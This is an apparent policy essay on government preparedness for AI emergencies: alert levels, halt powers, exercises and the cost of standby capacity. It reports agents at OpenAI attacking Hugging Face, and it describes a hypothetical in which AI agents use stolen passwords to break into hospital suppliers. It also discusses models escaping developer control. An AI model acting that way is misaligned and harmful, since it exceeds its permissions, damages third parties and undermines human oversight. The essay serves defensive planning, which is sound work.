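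Refilling the fund should be routine. The cyber fund's yearly payments were due to end in 2026, although officials can spend what remains until 2028. The American fund for oil spills has a better source of income, a tax on oil. The Coast Guard can draw on the fund at once, and the government then recovers the cost from whoever spilled the oil. A levy on large developers could likewise pay for an AI fund, and the government could bill the developer responsible for an emergency. It should send the bill only after investigators have settled the cause, because a developer that expects an immediate bill will be slower to report a fault.

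Auditors should check payments afterwards, since approval in advance would bring back the delay. The cyber fund sets aside a quarter of one per cent of its money, $50,000 a year, for Homeland Security's inspector general. The U.S. Code also requires Homeland Security to report on how far the money helped the response and recovery. Emergency purchasing attracts corruption, so an AI fund should publish each payment within 30 days, with the supplier's name and the reason for choosing it. Auditors should look at delays as well as waste. If a request for computing power waited nine hours for a signature, their report should give the length of the delay and the office where it occurred.

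## Decision procedures and how to rehearse them

If a request for computing power goes unsigned for nine hours, the most likely reason is that nobody had decided who could sign it at night. Halt orders, reservists and emergency funds save time only if officials already know who may use them, on what evidence and by when. Someone has to write those rules down, and the people who would apply them have to practise, because mistakes in a plan often appear only when people try to follow it.

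### The WHO's single alarm

In January 2020 the World Health Organization had one formal alarm, the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern". Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could declare one after hearing a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided. Several members thought it was too early, partly because they could recommend only a full emergency or nothing, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, after the committee met again and agreed. In that week confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, though some of the increase came from wider testing.

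The WHO's week of delay in declaring COVID-19 an emergency probably mattered less than governments' inaction afterwards. The declaration carried only advice, and many governments did little until 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the WHO's emergency rules. The independent panel that reviewed the international response in 2021 thought the outbreak probably met the conditions for an emergency by 22 January, but it was more critical of the governments that wasted February.

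WHO members amended the rules in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most of them in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one. It applies when a disease is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require closer international action. The new level gives governments a clearer signal in the worst cases. It would not have helped the committee on 23 January, whose members were worried but unsure. Some countries had proposed a lower alert, but it was dropped during the negotiations.

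An AI body will be worried but unsure much more often than it will face a proven emergency, so it needs the lower alert level most. Each level also has to change what officials do. Otherwise they may respond to an alert as most governments responded to the one of 30 January.

### What to settle on paper

The table gives one possible scheme for a British institute. It assumes that Parliament has created a power to halt a deployment, which it has not yet done.

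| Level | Minimum evidence | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One credible report | Duty officer | 1 hour | The level starts automatically |
| Alert | Testers have reproduced the fault, or a second independent source has confirmed it | Director of the institute | 2 hours | The duty officer starts it |
| Emergency | A written finding that meets the legal trigger for a halt | Minister | 2 hours | The director may impose a partial measure for 24 hours |
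| National emergency | Serious harm in several sectors, or more than one department can handle | The Prime Minister's AI committee | 4 hours | The minister stays in charge |

At the Watch level, the duty officer can phone the developer, have logs preserved and spend small sums. At the Alert level, the director can call up reservists, warn likely victims and ask the developer for voluntary limits. Only the two upper levels allow a halt order.

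Several Watch reports about one developer should together start an Alert, for example if there are three within 60 days. OpenAI had three warnings in the seven weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its staff restarted the tests on 7 July, after the third. Under this rule, if OpenAI had reported each warning promptly, the institute's director would have been in charge before the restart.

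Officials can record the minimum evidence on a one-page form. It should state what happened, who reported it, which system is probably responsible and how sure the testers are. It should also name a result that would prove the suspicion wrong, so that testers know what to look for first. When the time limit expires, the person in charge decides based on whatever the form contains.

Few procedures cover the case where nobody decides. The model then keeps running, which is a poor default in an emergency. Under the cost rule for halts, partial measures make sense at much lower probabilities of harm than a complete shutdown does. Disabling one function for a day is therefore a reasonable default, and a minister who disagrees can cancel it with a phone call.

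Every decision-maker needs deputies with the same power. If the director has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, one emergency in five will go at least an hour without anyone able to decide. With two deputies who are equally easy to reach, that falls to one in 125 (0.2³), if each person's availability is independent of the others'. The risk is higher if all three are on the same flight or at the same party conference, so the rota should keep them apart.

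Departments must also agree who leads. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) explains why using the existing cyberattack plan for an AI emergency may fail in Australia, where that plan covers damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon damages none of these, and the plan would put the cybersecurity minister in charge of a problem that belongs mostly to health and police officials. A simpler rule would put the institute's parent department in charge of the model in every case, while the department responsible for whatever the model is harming would deal with the harm.

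One named person should speak to the public and another to foreign governments. December's confused announcements about cryptography came from organisations that had not agreed on a message, so the institute should have a draft announcement ready for each likely kind of emergency, with spaces for what is affected, what is not, what people should do and when they will hear more. British officials would usually call Washington first, because American companies make most of the models that Britons use. Chatham House recommends back-channels between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, because multilateral meetings are too slow for an emergency. Officials should ring each contact number every month, because the people who answer change, and CAISI alone lost two directors in 2026.

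### China's four levels

The Strategist described China in February 2026 as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. A year earlier, China's leaders had issued a general emergency plan that covers every kind of disaster. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that it lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. According to the text published by Xinhua, the state news agency, in *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, the plan governs the central leadership's response to the gravest emergencies, and local authorities generally take charge of the rest.

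In September 2025, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards issued a more detailed guide for generative AI, with four levels of severity. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into 10 categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. The guide grades incidents by factors including the importance of the service and data affected and the size of business losses.

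Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* sets out the guide's four phases:

| Phase | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Writes a response plan for each category and level, forms a response team, trains it and holds drills |
| Monitoring and early warning | Analyses data from the service and sets up automatic alerts |
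| Response | Assesses the incident, activates the plan, investigates, fixes the fault, then restores and tests the service |
| Review and improvement | Evaluates what happened, runs simulations and updates the plan |

Providers report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately and less serious ones through a routine procedure. The scheme's main advantage is that a grade leads directly to a plan. An engineer who has graded a data leak can look up what to do next without waiting for a meeting.

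The guide is a recommendation, however, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. Grading by losses could also understate the danger of a model that had escaped its developer's control. If the model had not yet damaged anything, it might score low in the hours when it would be easiest to stop. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance, with safety measures attached to each. A developer would then have to act when a model reached a threshold, even if it had not caused any loss.

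China's regulators faced a small test in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the central authorities moved swiftly to restrict it in government agencies and state-owned companies. They could act quickly because the state already controlled these organisations. Ordering a private developer to halt during a real attack would be a harder test.

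### What pandemic exercises found

Britain rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health service, eight local emergency forums and six prisons. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) describes the scenario, in which up to half the population would fall ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 would die. Participants worked from their usual offices, and ministers and officials held four meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee.

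The exercise exposed basic faults in the country's pandemic plans. There was no overview of them. Some referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some organisations had no written plan and relied on the memories of staff who had worked through swine flu in 2009. Public Health England recommended a single document setting out each organisation's role and how they would work together. It also found that there were enough staff to attend meetings of all eight local forums in the exercise, but there would not be enough in a real pandemic, when every forum would need them.

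Cygnus also left out the hardest decisions about timing. It began in week seven of the pandemic, and the planners had scheduled the COBR meetings in advance, so nobody had to decide when to act on an early warning or when to call a meeting. A minister confirmed in a parliamentary answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), that the exercise was not designed to find ways of preventing widespread infection.

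The government accepted all 22 of the exercise's recommendations and maintains in its *Annex A* that it acted on every one. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) discusses the exercises under the heading "A lack of action". The Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 by the time of the pandemic, having paused much of the work in 2018 to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. An official paper submitted to the Inquiry matched the lessons partly to "business-as-usual" work, which makes it hard to tell who was supposed to finish what.

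The single document that Public Health England recommended is the clearest example. The UK government (2026) dates its Pandemic Concept of Operations, which defines roles and decision-making in central government, to 2025, nine years after the exercise and five years after the pandemic began.

One recommendation that did help was to draft a flu bill. Officials wrote it after Exercise Cygnus and used it as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. The draft lacked some of the powers they needed, so the government now plans to have a modular bill covering every route of infection by March 2027.

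The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. Twelve states and most of the relevant federal agencies rehearsed their response to a simulated flu that travellers brought back from China and that killed 586,000 Americans. The health department's draft report, which The New York Times obtained in March 2020, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and state officials who did not know whom to ask for supplies. That month, the White House moved leadership of the real response from the health department to FEMA, the disaster agency. Officials had learned of the problem about five months before the pandemic and had not solved it.

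Britain's next big exercise, Pegasus, did include the early stages. Its three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of an invented enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase. The government found that it needed clearer decision-making roles, particularly for local bodies, a finding similar to that from Cygnus in 2016.

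Peers questioned how realistic the Pegasus exercise was in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). Baroness Finn objected that exercise days held weeks apart could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. Lord Scriven said local forums understood their roles better afterwards but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. The minister promised one major national exercise a year, with published findings. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a report within three months of an exercise ending, followed by an action plan. The full Pegasus report is due this winter, more than a year after the main exercise days, partly because a recovery phase is planned for the summer.

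### Whether exercises improve real performance

Researchers can rarely test directly whether exercises improve emergency response, because large emergencies are rare and nobody can randomly assign them to prepared and unprepared governments. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed 64 studies and found that participants generally felt more knowledgeable and confident afterwards, and that exercises exposed gaps in plans. Few of the studies could show a better response to a later emergency.

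The best experiments come from hospitals, where emergencies are frequent and small. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises, choosing at random whether the team would have a written checklist. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with a checklist and 23% without one. This is good evidence for writing procedures down, although the patients were mannequins and the teams knew researchers were watching.

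Evidence that rehearsal helps real patients is mixed. Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied a Bristol hospital that made its maternity staff practise for births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. The injury rate in such births fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study compared the years before and after the training, so other improvements in care might explain some of the fall. Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) ran a larger randomised trial in Scotland, which introduced a similar programme to maternity units in stages. They found no effect on the share of babies born in poor condition, but the units had struggled to deliver the training as planned. Rehearsal probably helps most when staff practise one specific task repeatedly and their managers take it seriously. An AI emergency is much less predictable than a difficult birth, so an institute should expect smaller gains.

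An exercise can also reveal a problem that nobody then fixes. Before the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, exercises had shown that the police duty officer running the first stage of the response to a terrorist attack could become overloaded, but police managers did not fix this. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer was overwhelmed, other emergency services could not get through, and fire crews took more than two hours to arrive. The scheme in the table also relies on a duty officer, so a second person on the same shift should answer the phone.

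### AI exercises so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, spent four hours discussing an attack on a system that used AI. A second exercise, in September, was set in the financial sector. CISA used both to write a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. The guide mostly covers who should tell whom about an incident and doesn't specify who would order a model to be stopped.

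That gap extends beyond one agency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It urged developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The Future Society, a non-profit that works with American officials to test how AI laws would hold up in a security crisis, similarly complains that although three jurisdictions now require companies to report incidents, no federal plan covers what happens when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

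RAND has also published the results of its own exercises. In one, called "Robot Insurgency", players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during deadly cyberattacks on American infrastructure, without knowing at first that AI agents were behind them. Their discussions kept returning to who was responsible, because they would respond very differently to a hostile government, a criminal gang and a runaway AI system. The attack on Hugging Face raised the same question a few months later, and the two companies did not answer it until 20 July. An institute should therefore agree on measures that are right whoever is responsible, such as disabling stolen passwords, and take them without waiting for the answer.

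A discussion around a table can reveal a disagreement like this with little effort, but it cannot show how long a developer takes to produce its logs, because nobody asks for any. The next step is to run a good scenario using real telephones and computers. Wasil and colleagues wrote a suitable one in 2024, in which a company uses a dangerous model for its own research because it fears losing to a competitor. Some of its employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. An institute could run this scenario with a real employee, who would have to find the number and persuade whoever answered.

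### One incident, two agencies

A hypothetical incident shows where rehearsal would save time. At 6 pm on a Friday, AI agents working for an accounting firm begin using stolen passwords to break into companies that supply hospitals. Two agencies have the same legal powers, access agreement and reserve list, but only one has practised using them, every few months, with hospital suppliers and the developer.

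| Time | Unrehearsed agency | Rehearsed agency |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 pm | The break-ins begin | The break-ins begin |
| 11 pm | A supplier notices strange logins and emails the agency's general address | The supplier notices the logins and looks up the emergency number |
| Midnight | – | The duty officer takes the call and starts a Watch |
| Saturday, 1 am | – | The developer's engineer is on the phone and preserves the logs |
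| 3 am | – | Testers have the logs open, and a lawyer starts filling in a draft order |
| 7 am | – | The testers confirm which agents are responsible |
| 8 am | – | The minister's deputy signs an order to stop those agents |
| 9 am | Someone reads the email | The developer has suspended the accounts and is searching for other copies |
| 10 am | Staff are ringing the developer's press office | The last copy stops |
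| 2 pm | They reach an engineer | – |
| 5 pm | The testers replace their expired passwords and open the logs | – |
| Sunday, 3 am | The testers confirm which agents are responsible | – |
| Noon | The minister signs an order, after two departments have argued over who leads and lawyers have drafted it from nothing | – |
| 6 pm | The last copy stops, after the developer has overlooked some on a partner's servers | – |

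In the response-time calculation, the unrehearsed agency takes 15 hours to detect the incident, 18 to verify it, 9 to decide and 6 to carry out the decision, for a total of 48. The rehearsed agency takes 6, 7, 1 and 2 hours for the same steps, for a total of 16. Of the 32 hours saved, 11 come from verification, 9 from detection, 8 from the decision and 4 from execution.

Rehearsal could reduce the damage by a larger proportion than it reduces the response time. If the agents start with one company and the number of victims doubles every eight hours, there are four victims after 16 hours and 64 after 48. In real attacks the number of victims does not double indefinitely, and the times in the table are guesses. But even if rehearsal saved only half as much time, the attack would end after 32 hours with 16 victims, a quarter as many as without rehearsal.

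The unrehearsed agency loses most of its time to an unread email, a press office, expired passwords and a missing template. None of its delays involves a difficult judgement. These problems are easy to fix once someone has found them, and an exercise is the safest way to find them.

### Rehearsing for the wrong crisis

Critics of exercises find their best evidence in British pandemic planning. Officials had prepared for flu and assumed that they could not stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so they had barely planned for mass testing or lockdowns when a coronavirus arrived instead. Repeated exercises based on the same assumption may have made it harder to question. An AI institute that always practised for stolen passwords could likewise be slow to recognise a biological threat.

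However, Britain had also rehearsed for a coronavirus. In February 2016, health officials worked through a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. They agreed to study how South Korea had handled the disease and to plan for quarantining contacts. Better follow-up would have left the country much more prepared for 2020. The fault was therefore partly in the choice of scenario and partly in what officials did afterwards.

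Much of what people practise is also useful in other kinds of crisis. In the invented incident, only the testers' speed at reading the logs depends on having seen something similar. If the agents did something entirely new and the rehearsed agency's testers needed ten hours to understand the logs instead of four, the whole response would take 22 hours, still less than half the other agency's 48.

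The British health department's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (DHSC, 2026) says that the planners of the Pegasus exercise deliberately chose a disease unlike those of recent pandemics. An AI institute could alternate between scenarios involving misuse, loss of control and a faulty model that many services rely on, and let outsiders write at least one scenario a year. Some exercises should combine two emergencies. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) concluded in November that most British plans deal with one crisis at a time and are largely out of date for that reason. Rehearsing an AI-enabled cyberattack during a hospital outage would test whether both response teams were counting on the same engineers.

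### Judging an exercise

An AI exercise that includes the checks below would be more useful than a day of discussion. An institute could run the checks separately, since a minister doesn't need to attend a two-hour test of the telephone list.

| Check | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Timed decisions | Observers record when each warning arrived and when someone with authority acted on it. Participants call their own meetings |
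| A real call-up | Reservists get no notice, at least once at night or on a weekend. Observers count those who start a real task |
| Live access to a model | Testers connect to a developer's real model by the emergency route, in a sealed test system, and the developer stops every running copy |
| Missing people | The organisers remove the main decision-maker halfway through, and a deputy takes over within the time limit |
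| A false alarm | In some exercises the model is harmless, and officials stand down without ordering a halt |
| Findings with owners and deadlines | Each fault has a named person and a date. The institute publishes what it safely can within three months and repeats the part that failed |

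## What standby capacity costs and when it is worth paying for

Reservists, standby contracts and live exercises cost money every year, including the many years without an emergency. Public health officials have long paid for such capacity, with disappointing results. Before COVID-19, the United States and Britain had both spent money on emergency vaccine factories and stockpiles of protective equipment, but much of what they had paid for was not ready in 2020.

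### Factories without orders

In 2012 the US health department hired two companies and a university to run three centres that could switch to making vaccines in a pandemic. Their target was at least 50 million finished doses of flu vaccine within four months. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, puts the government's spending on buildings, equipment and training at about $400 million.

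The department then ordered an average of only about $4 million a year from the centres across the whole programme, although officials and one of the centres estimated that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. Officials had expected commercial customers to fill the gap, but drug companies worried that the government would push them out in an emergency, and the centres had no history of making approved products. A 2018 review found that two of the centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%.

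The programme's managers wanted money to keep the centres ready as emergency factories for the United States, but the department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 included none. Officials also avoided formally declaring a centre ready, because that would have obliged them to pay fees they had no money for.

In May 2020 the government awarded a $628 million contract to Emergent BioSolutions, which ran the centre in Baltimore. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), inspectors who visited in April had found that employees lacked training for their tasks and that the plant did too little to keep products apart. That summer Emergent acknowledged that most of its temporary staff had little or no experience making drugs.

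In March 2021 Emergent told the health department that it had contaminated millions of doses, and production stopped from April to July. By August 2022 more than 525 million doses had gone to waste, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, including about 225 million made after the restart. The FDA released more than 180 million doses made before the shutdown. The health department said it had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it ended the contract, though GAO lists payments of $506 million.

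Officials told GAO that years without regular work had left the centres without enough experienced staff or tested quality controls. That can't fully explain what happened in Baltimore, where employees removed the labels from suspect batches just before an FDA visit. But the lack of work also made the centres hard to judge, because officials had little production to inspect. An AI safety institute would have the same difficulty judging a security firm it kept under contract but never used.

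### Expired masks and a sold vaccine centre

Britain's stockpile of protective equipment had been ageing in a warehouse. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, found that England held 3.8 million masks in January 2020, but officials expected only 1.3 million (34%) to be usable by April. In October 2019, England had less than a quarter of its target for aprons and gloves. The Health Secretary did not learn the details until February 2020. Buying a new item typically took a year. For example, advisers recommended stocking 20 million gowns in June 2019, and the stockpile still had none in January 2020.

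To save on storage, officials had relied partly on "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers would deliver more equipment when a pandemic began, and they checked every six months that the suppliers could do so. But when officials activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, the suppliers could not deliver, because countries everywhere wanted the same goods and most of them came from China. Officials had no backup plan. The UK's governments then bought £14.9 billion of protective equipment at inflated prices and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Some waste was unavoidable because nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, but preventing even 1% of it through better preparation would have saved about £100 million.

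The American stockpile had similar problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) found that staff distributed their limited supplies well but could not meet demand, and that funding had not kept pace with the stockpile's growing role. Eleven Myanmar reported that 2,109 ventilators were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed in the summer of 2019 and a dispute over its replacement lasted until late January. But once the pandemic had begun, the health department committed $6.1 billion of relief funds to the stockpile, according to GAO.

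Britain also tried to build an emergency vaccine factory. In 2018 the government allocated £65 million to the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire, which would develop new vaccines and, in an emergency, make one to three million doses within three months. Construction had barely begun when the pandemic started. The government raised total funding to about £205 million to speed up the project, but the centre never opened, as a senior official confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

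In April 2022 the centre's board sold it to Catalent, an American company that planned to spend up to £120 million on finishing it, according to Research Professional News' *US company plans to invest up to £120 million to complete construction*. By January 2025 Catalent's site was mothballed. The Treasury had expected the government to have a right to take over production in an epidemic, but the government had no such right after the sale.

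The Office for Life Sciences' *Vaccine Onshoring Programme Monitoring Report 2022/23* (2025) defended the decision to stop on the grounds that the country no longer needed the plant. That argument had some merit, because Oxford Biomedica, a working manufacturer in which the government had invested, had supplied most of the Oxford vaccine that Britain used. The government also recovered £80 million from the centre for other manufacturing projects. But it was slow to commit the rest of its money for domestic vaccine production. By the time of its first annual report, it had legally committed only about £94.5 million of the £429.5 million set aside in 2021.

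### A break-even calculation

In a foreword for the Tony Blair Institute, Jonathan Van-Tam, England's former deputy chief medical officer, compares preparedness to an insurance premium and argues that governments must pay it in advance. The comparison is useful, but an insurer owes a fixed sum after a disaster, while standby capacity is worth something only if it works.

Suppose the capacity costs C a year, an emergency happens in any given year with probability p, and readiness shortens the response by h hours. If each hour saved avoids a loss of L, the expected saving is p × h × L a year. The capacity pays for itself when

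p × h × L > C, which rearranges to L > C / (p × h).

For illustration, let C be £50 million, about three-quarters of AISI's annual budget. If p is 5%, or one emergency every 20 years on average, and h is 48, then L must exceed 50 / (0.05 × 48), or about £21 million an hour. Over 48 hours, readiness would have to reduce the cost of each emergency by £1 billion.

Standing powers can add a further cost, because officials will sometimes halt a harmless system. If a needless halt costs £200 million and happens once every ten years, the average cost is £20 million a year. The threshold then rises to 70 / (0.05 × 48), or about £29 million an hour. With one needless halt every year, the threshold would rise to £104 million an hour, and the halts would cost four times as much as the staff and contracts.

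The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Loss avoided per hour needed to break even | With £20 million a year of needless halts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: £50 million a year, 5%, 48 hours | £21 million | £29 million |
| An emergency every 100 years (1%) | £104 million | £146 million |
| An emergency every five years (20%) | £5 million | £7 million |
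| Readiness saves only 12 hours | £83 million | £117 million |
| Capacity costs only £10 million a year | £4 million | £13 million |

Cost estimates for recent computer failures give some idea of realistic hourly losses. Parametrix and Kovrr studied the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, and CyberCube studied an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost of a 2025 cyberattack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

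| Event | Estimated loss | Assumed duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | $5.4 billion | Five days | About £35 million |
| CrowdStrike, British economy | £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion | Five days | £14 million to £19 million |
| Amazon cloud outage, insured losses only | $38 million to $581 million | 15 hours | £2 million to £29 million |
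| Jaguar Land Rover, British economy | £1.9 billion | Five weeks | About £2 million |

The British figures all fall below the £21 million threshold, even though they include losses that a faster response would not have avoided. Skilled investigators on standby could have done little to speed up the repairs after CrowdStrike's faulty update. A £50 million programme is therefore hard to justify if it will deal with nothing worse than one ordinary outage every 20 years. It is much easier to justify if serious emergencies come every five years, or if an attack would keep spreading until somebody stopped it.

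The average hourly loss is misleading for a spreading attack. In the earlier example of stolen passwords, the number of victims doubled every eight hours, so the attack reached half of them in its last eight hours. Stopping such an attack an hour earlier avoids far more than the average hourly loss. It is better to estimate the total loss with and without readiness, and to compare the difference with the £1 billion.

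### What the calculation leaves uncertain

Nobody knows p, the annual probability of a major AI emergency. Three years without one would not rule out even a high p. If p were 63% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of three quiet years in a row (0.37³). The risk may also change from year to year, and the models of 2023 are a poor guide to those of 2027.

Instead of guessing p, officials can calculate how high it must be to justify the spending. If readiness would save 48 hours at £15 million an hour, each emergency would cost £720 million less, and the £50 million is worth paying when p is above 50 / 720, or about 7%. Ministers then have to decide only whether they expect such an emergency at least once every 14 years. They may still disagree, but only about how often to expect one, and they can revise that estimate after each near miss.

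Extreme losses are harder to account for. Suppose readiness would avoid £200 million in most emergencies but £100 billion in one out of 50. The average saving is then about £2.2 billion per emergency, more than twice what the programme needs to break even. Yet with an emergency every 20 years, the extreme one would come about once in 1,000 years, and without it the programme would recover only a fifth of its cost. Auditors could correctly report for generations that the money had been wasted. It is also unclear whether saving two days would make much difference in a catastrophe of that size. A sensible minister would want ordinary emergencies to justify most of the cost, and would treat protection against the extreme one as a bonus.

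AI equipment also goes out of date faster than masks, most of which last about five years. A test written for this year's models may be too easy for next year's, and a monitoring tool may miss tricks that newer agents have learned. If readiness saves 48 hours in its first year and loses a third of its value each year without maintenance, it saves 32 hours in the second year and 21 in the third. The threshold rises from £21 million an hour to £31 million and then £47 million, although the government still pays the same £50 million. Telephone lists, contracts and legal powers age more slowly, so they are safer to put in place early, while the test tools need regular use.

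### How to pay less

The easiest way to save money is to employ people who have useful work between emergencies. Twenty testers at £150,000 each cost £3 million a year. If they sit waiting, all of that is a standby cost, but if they spend 48 weeks a year on ordinary testing and four on emergency training, the standby cost is about £230,000. They also stay familiar with the newest models. But their ordinary work must be able to stop at short notice, and drug companies avoided the American vaccine centres because of that kind of interruption. AISI should tell developers beforehand which tests it would suspend, so that no product launch depends on them.

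Training people elsewhere in government is cheaper still. Hallett recommends emergency training for at least 20% of the staff who buy healthcare equipment, with a refresher each year. The government already employs these staff, so it gives up only a few days of their time. The same approach would suit government lawyers who might have to draft a halt order.

A government can pay a company to stand ready with skills it rarely needs. GAO recommended that the CDC consider signing contracts with test-kit makers before the next outbreak, and the CDC agreed. Britain's just-in-time contracts show the risk that a supplier can't serve all its clients at once. If a security firm with 30 investigators has promised 20 of them to each of five clients, it can keep its promise to only one when a large cyberattack leads all five to call. An institute should therefore pay for named people or reserved computers,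 and ask who else has a claim on them. It could also hold back half the annual fee until the firm passes an unannounced test. Emergent's contract required it to keep its plant ready, but the government kept paying after its own inspectors had found that the plant wasn't ready.

A large customer can go further and give a supplier regular business. The UK government made a ten-year agreement with the drug company Moderna, which would build a British plant able to make up to 250 million vaccines a year. The plant supplies the NHS in ordinary times, so its staff stay in practice and its machines stay in use. But the plant specialises in one type of vaccine, which is a drawback. An AI institute that bought all its emergency computing from one cloud company would take a similar risk, since that company's systems might be under attack.

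Countries can share some costs. If five of them ran a joint investigation team that cost £75 million a year, 50% more than a national one, each would pay £15 million and the threshold would fall to about £6 million an hour. Sharing works well for testing because the same few models are in use everywhere, so one team's results are useful to all five countries. Engineers who restore hospitals are hard to share because all five might need them on the same day. Decisions also slow down when many bodies must agree, as happened when it took months to buy gowns for the UK's four nations. And a partner can withhold help, as the United States did when it asked labs to keep new models from AISI. It is therefore safer to save money by sharing test tools and results than by sharing the only team.

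Industry fees would move the bill from taxpayers to developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Split equally among six large AI developers, £50 million would be about £8 million each, a small sum for a company with tens of billions in revenue. Fees would not make the capacity better value for the country as a whole, since somebody still pays the £50 million. But they would protect the budget in quiet years, which is when the American vaccine centres lost out to other priorities. The danger is that an institute starts to treat the companies as its customers. Parliament could reduce this risk by fixing the rate in law, so that a developer cannot bargain over its fee after a bad test result.

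It also helps to apply the break-even test to each part of a programme separately. Suppose the first £10 million, spent on a duty rota, contracts and exercises, saves 32 of the 48 hours, and the other £40 million saves the remaining 16. The first part breaks even if each hour saved is worth about £6 million, but the second does so only if each hour is worth £50 million. The average for the whole programme is £21 million, which can look reasonable even though most of the money goes on the part that is harder to justify.

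### Whether prevention or resilience would be a better use of the money

Money spent on safer models might prevent an emergency. The expected loss from an AI emergency is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, so cutting either by a fifth has the same value. If £50 million of research into controlling AI agents would reduce the probability from 5% to 4%, it is worth as much as standby capacity that reduces the damage from £5 billion to £4 billion. Nobody can measure either effect well, but prevention has a clear advantage where a fast response achieves little, such as after the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

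General resilience also helps in emergencies that have nothing to do with AI. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will cope with a faulty AI model, a flood, ransomware or another outage like CrowdStrike's. If some serious outage happens every two years, p is 50%, and £50 million that saved 48 hours each time would break even if each hour saved were worth only about £2 million. For biological threats, resilience may be the only thing that helps. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that software companies could fix many flaws within weeks of learning about them, whereas vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare.

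But resilience also decays. The expired British masks were this kind of general protection, and officials neglected them for the same reasons they might neglect an AI reserve. Resilience is expensive to spread across thousands of hospitals and companies, while one team that can find the cause of an attack serves them all. Many of the people who could investigate an emergency are testers who spend the rest of the year finding dangerous abilities before release, so part of the £50 million would pay for prevention anyway.

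The best reply concerns governments that can already halt a model, as the US government did by letter in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that officials without expertise or prepared options may see a crackdown as their only choice. CNAS similarly argues that a well-practised response would keep a single setback from causing a panic that holds the technology back for years. Suppose such a government's needless halts would cost £60 million a year without skilled testers and £20 million with them. The testers would then save £40 million a year even without a real emergency, leaving only £10 million of the £50 million to justify. The threshold would fall from £21 million an hour to about £4 million.

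## Preventing the misuse of emergency powers

In the calculations so far, needless halts were honest mistakes, but officials can also misuse emergency powers on purpose, and many did during COVID-19. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg tracked emergency measures in 144 countries. It rated each government on seven kinds of violation, including measures with no time limit, curbs on the legislature, abusive enforcement and restrictions on the media, and combined the ratings into one index. For 2020, it recorded major or moderate violations in 32 democracies and 55 autocracies, or 60% of the countries.

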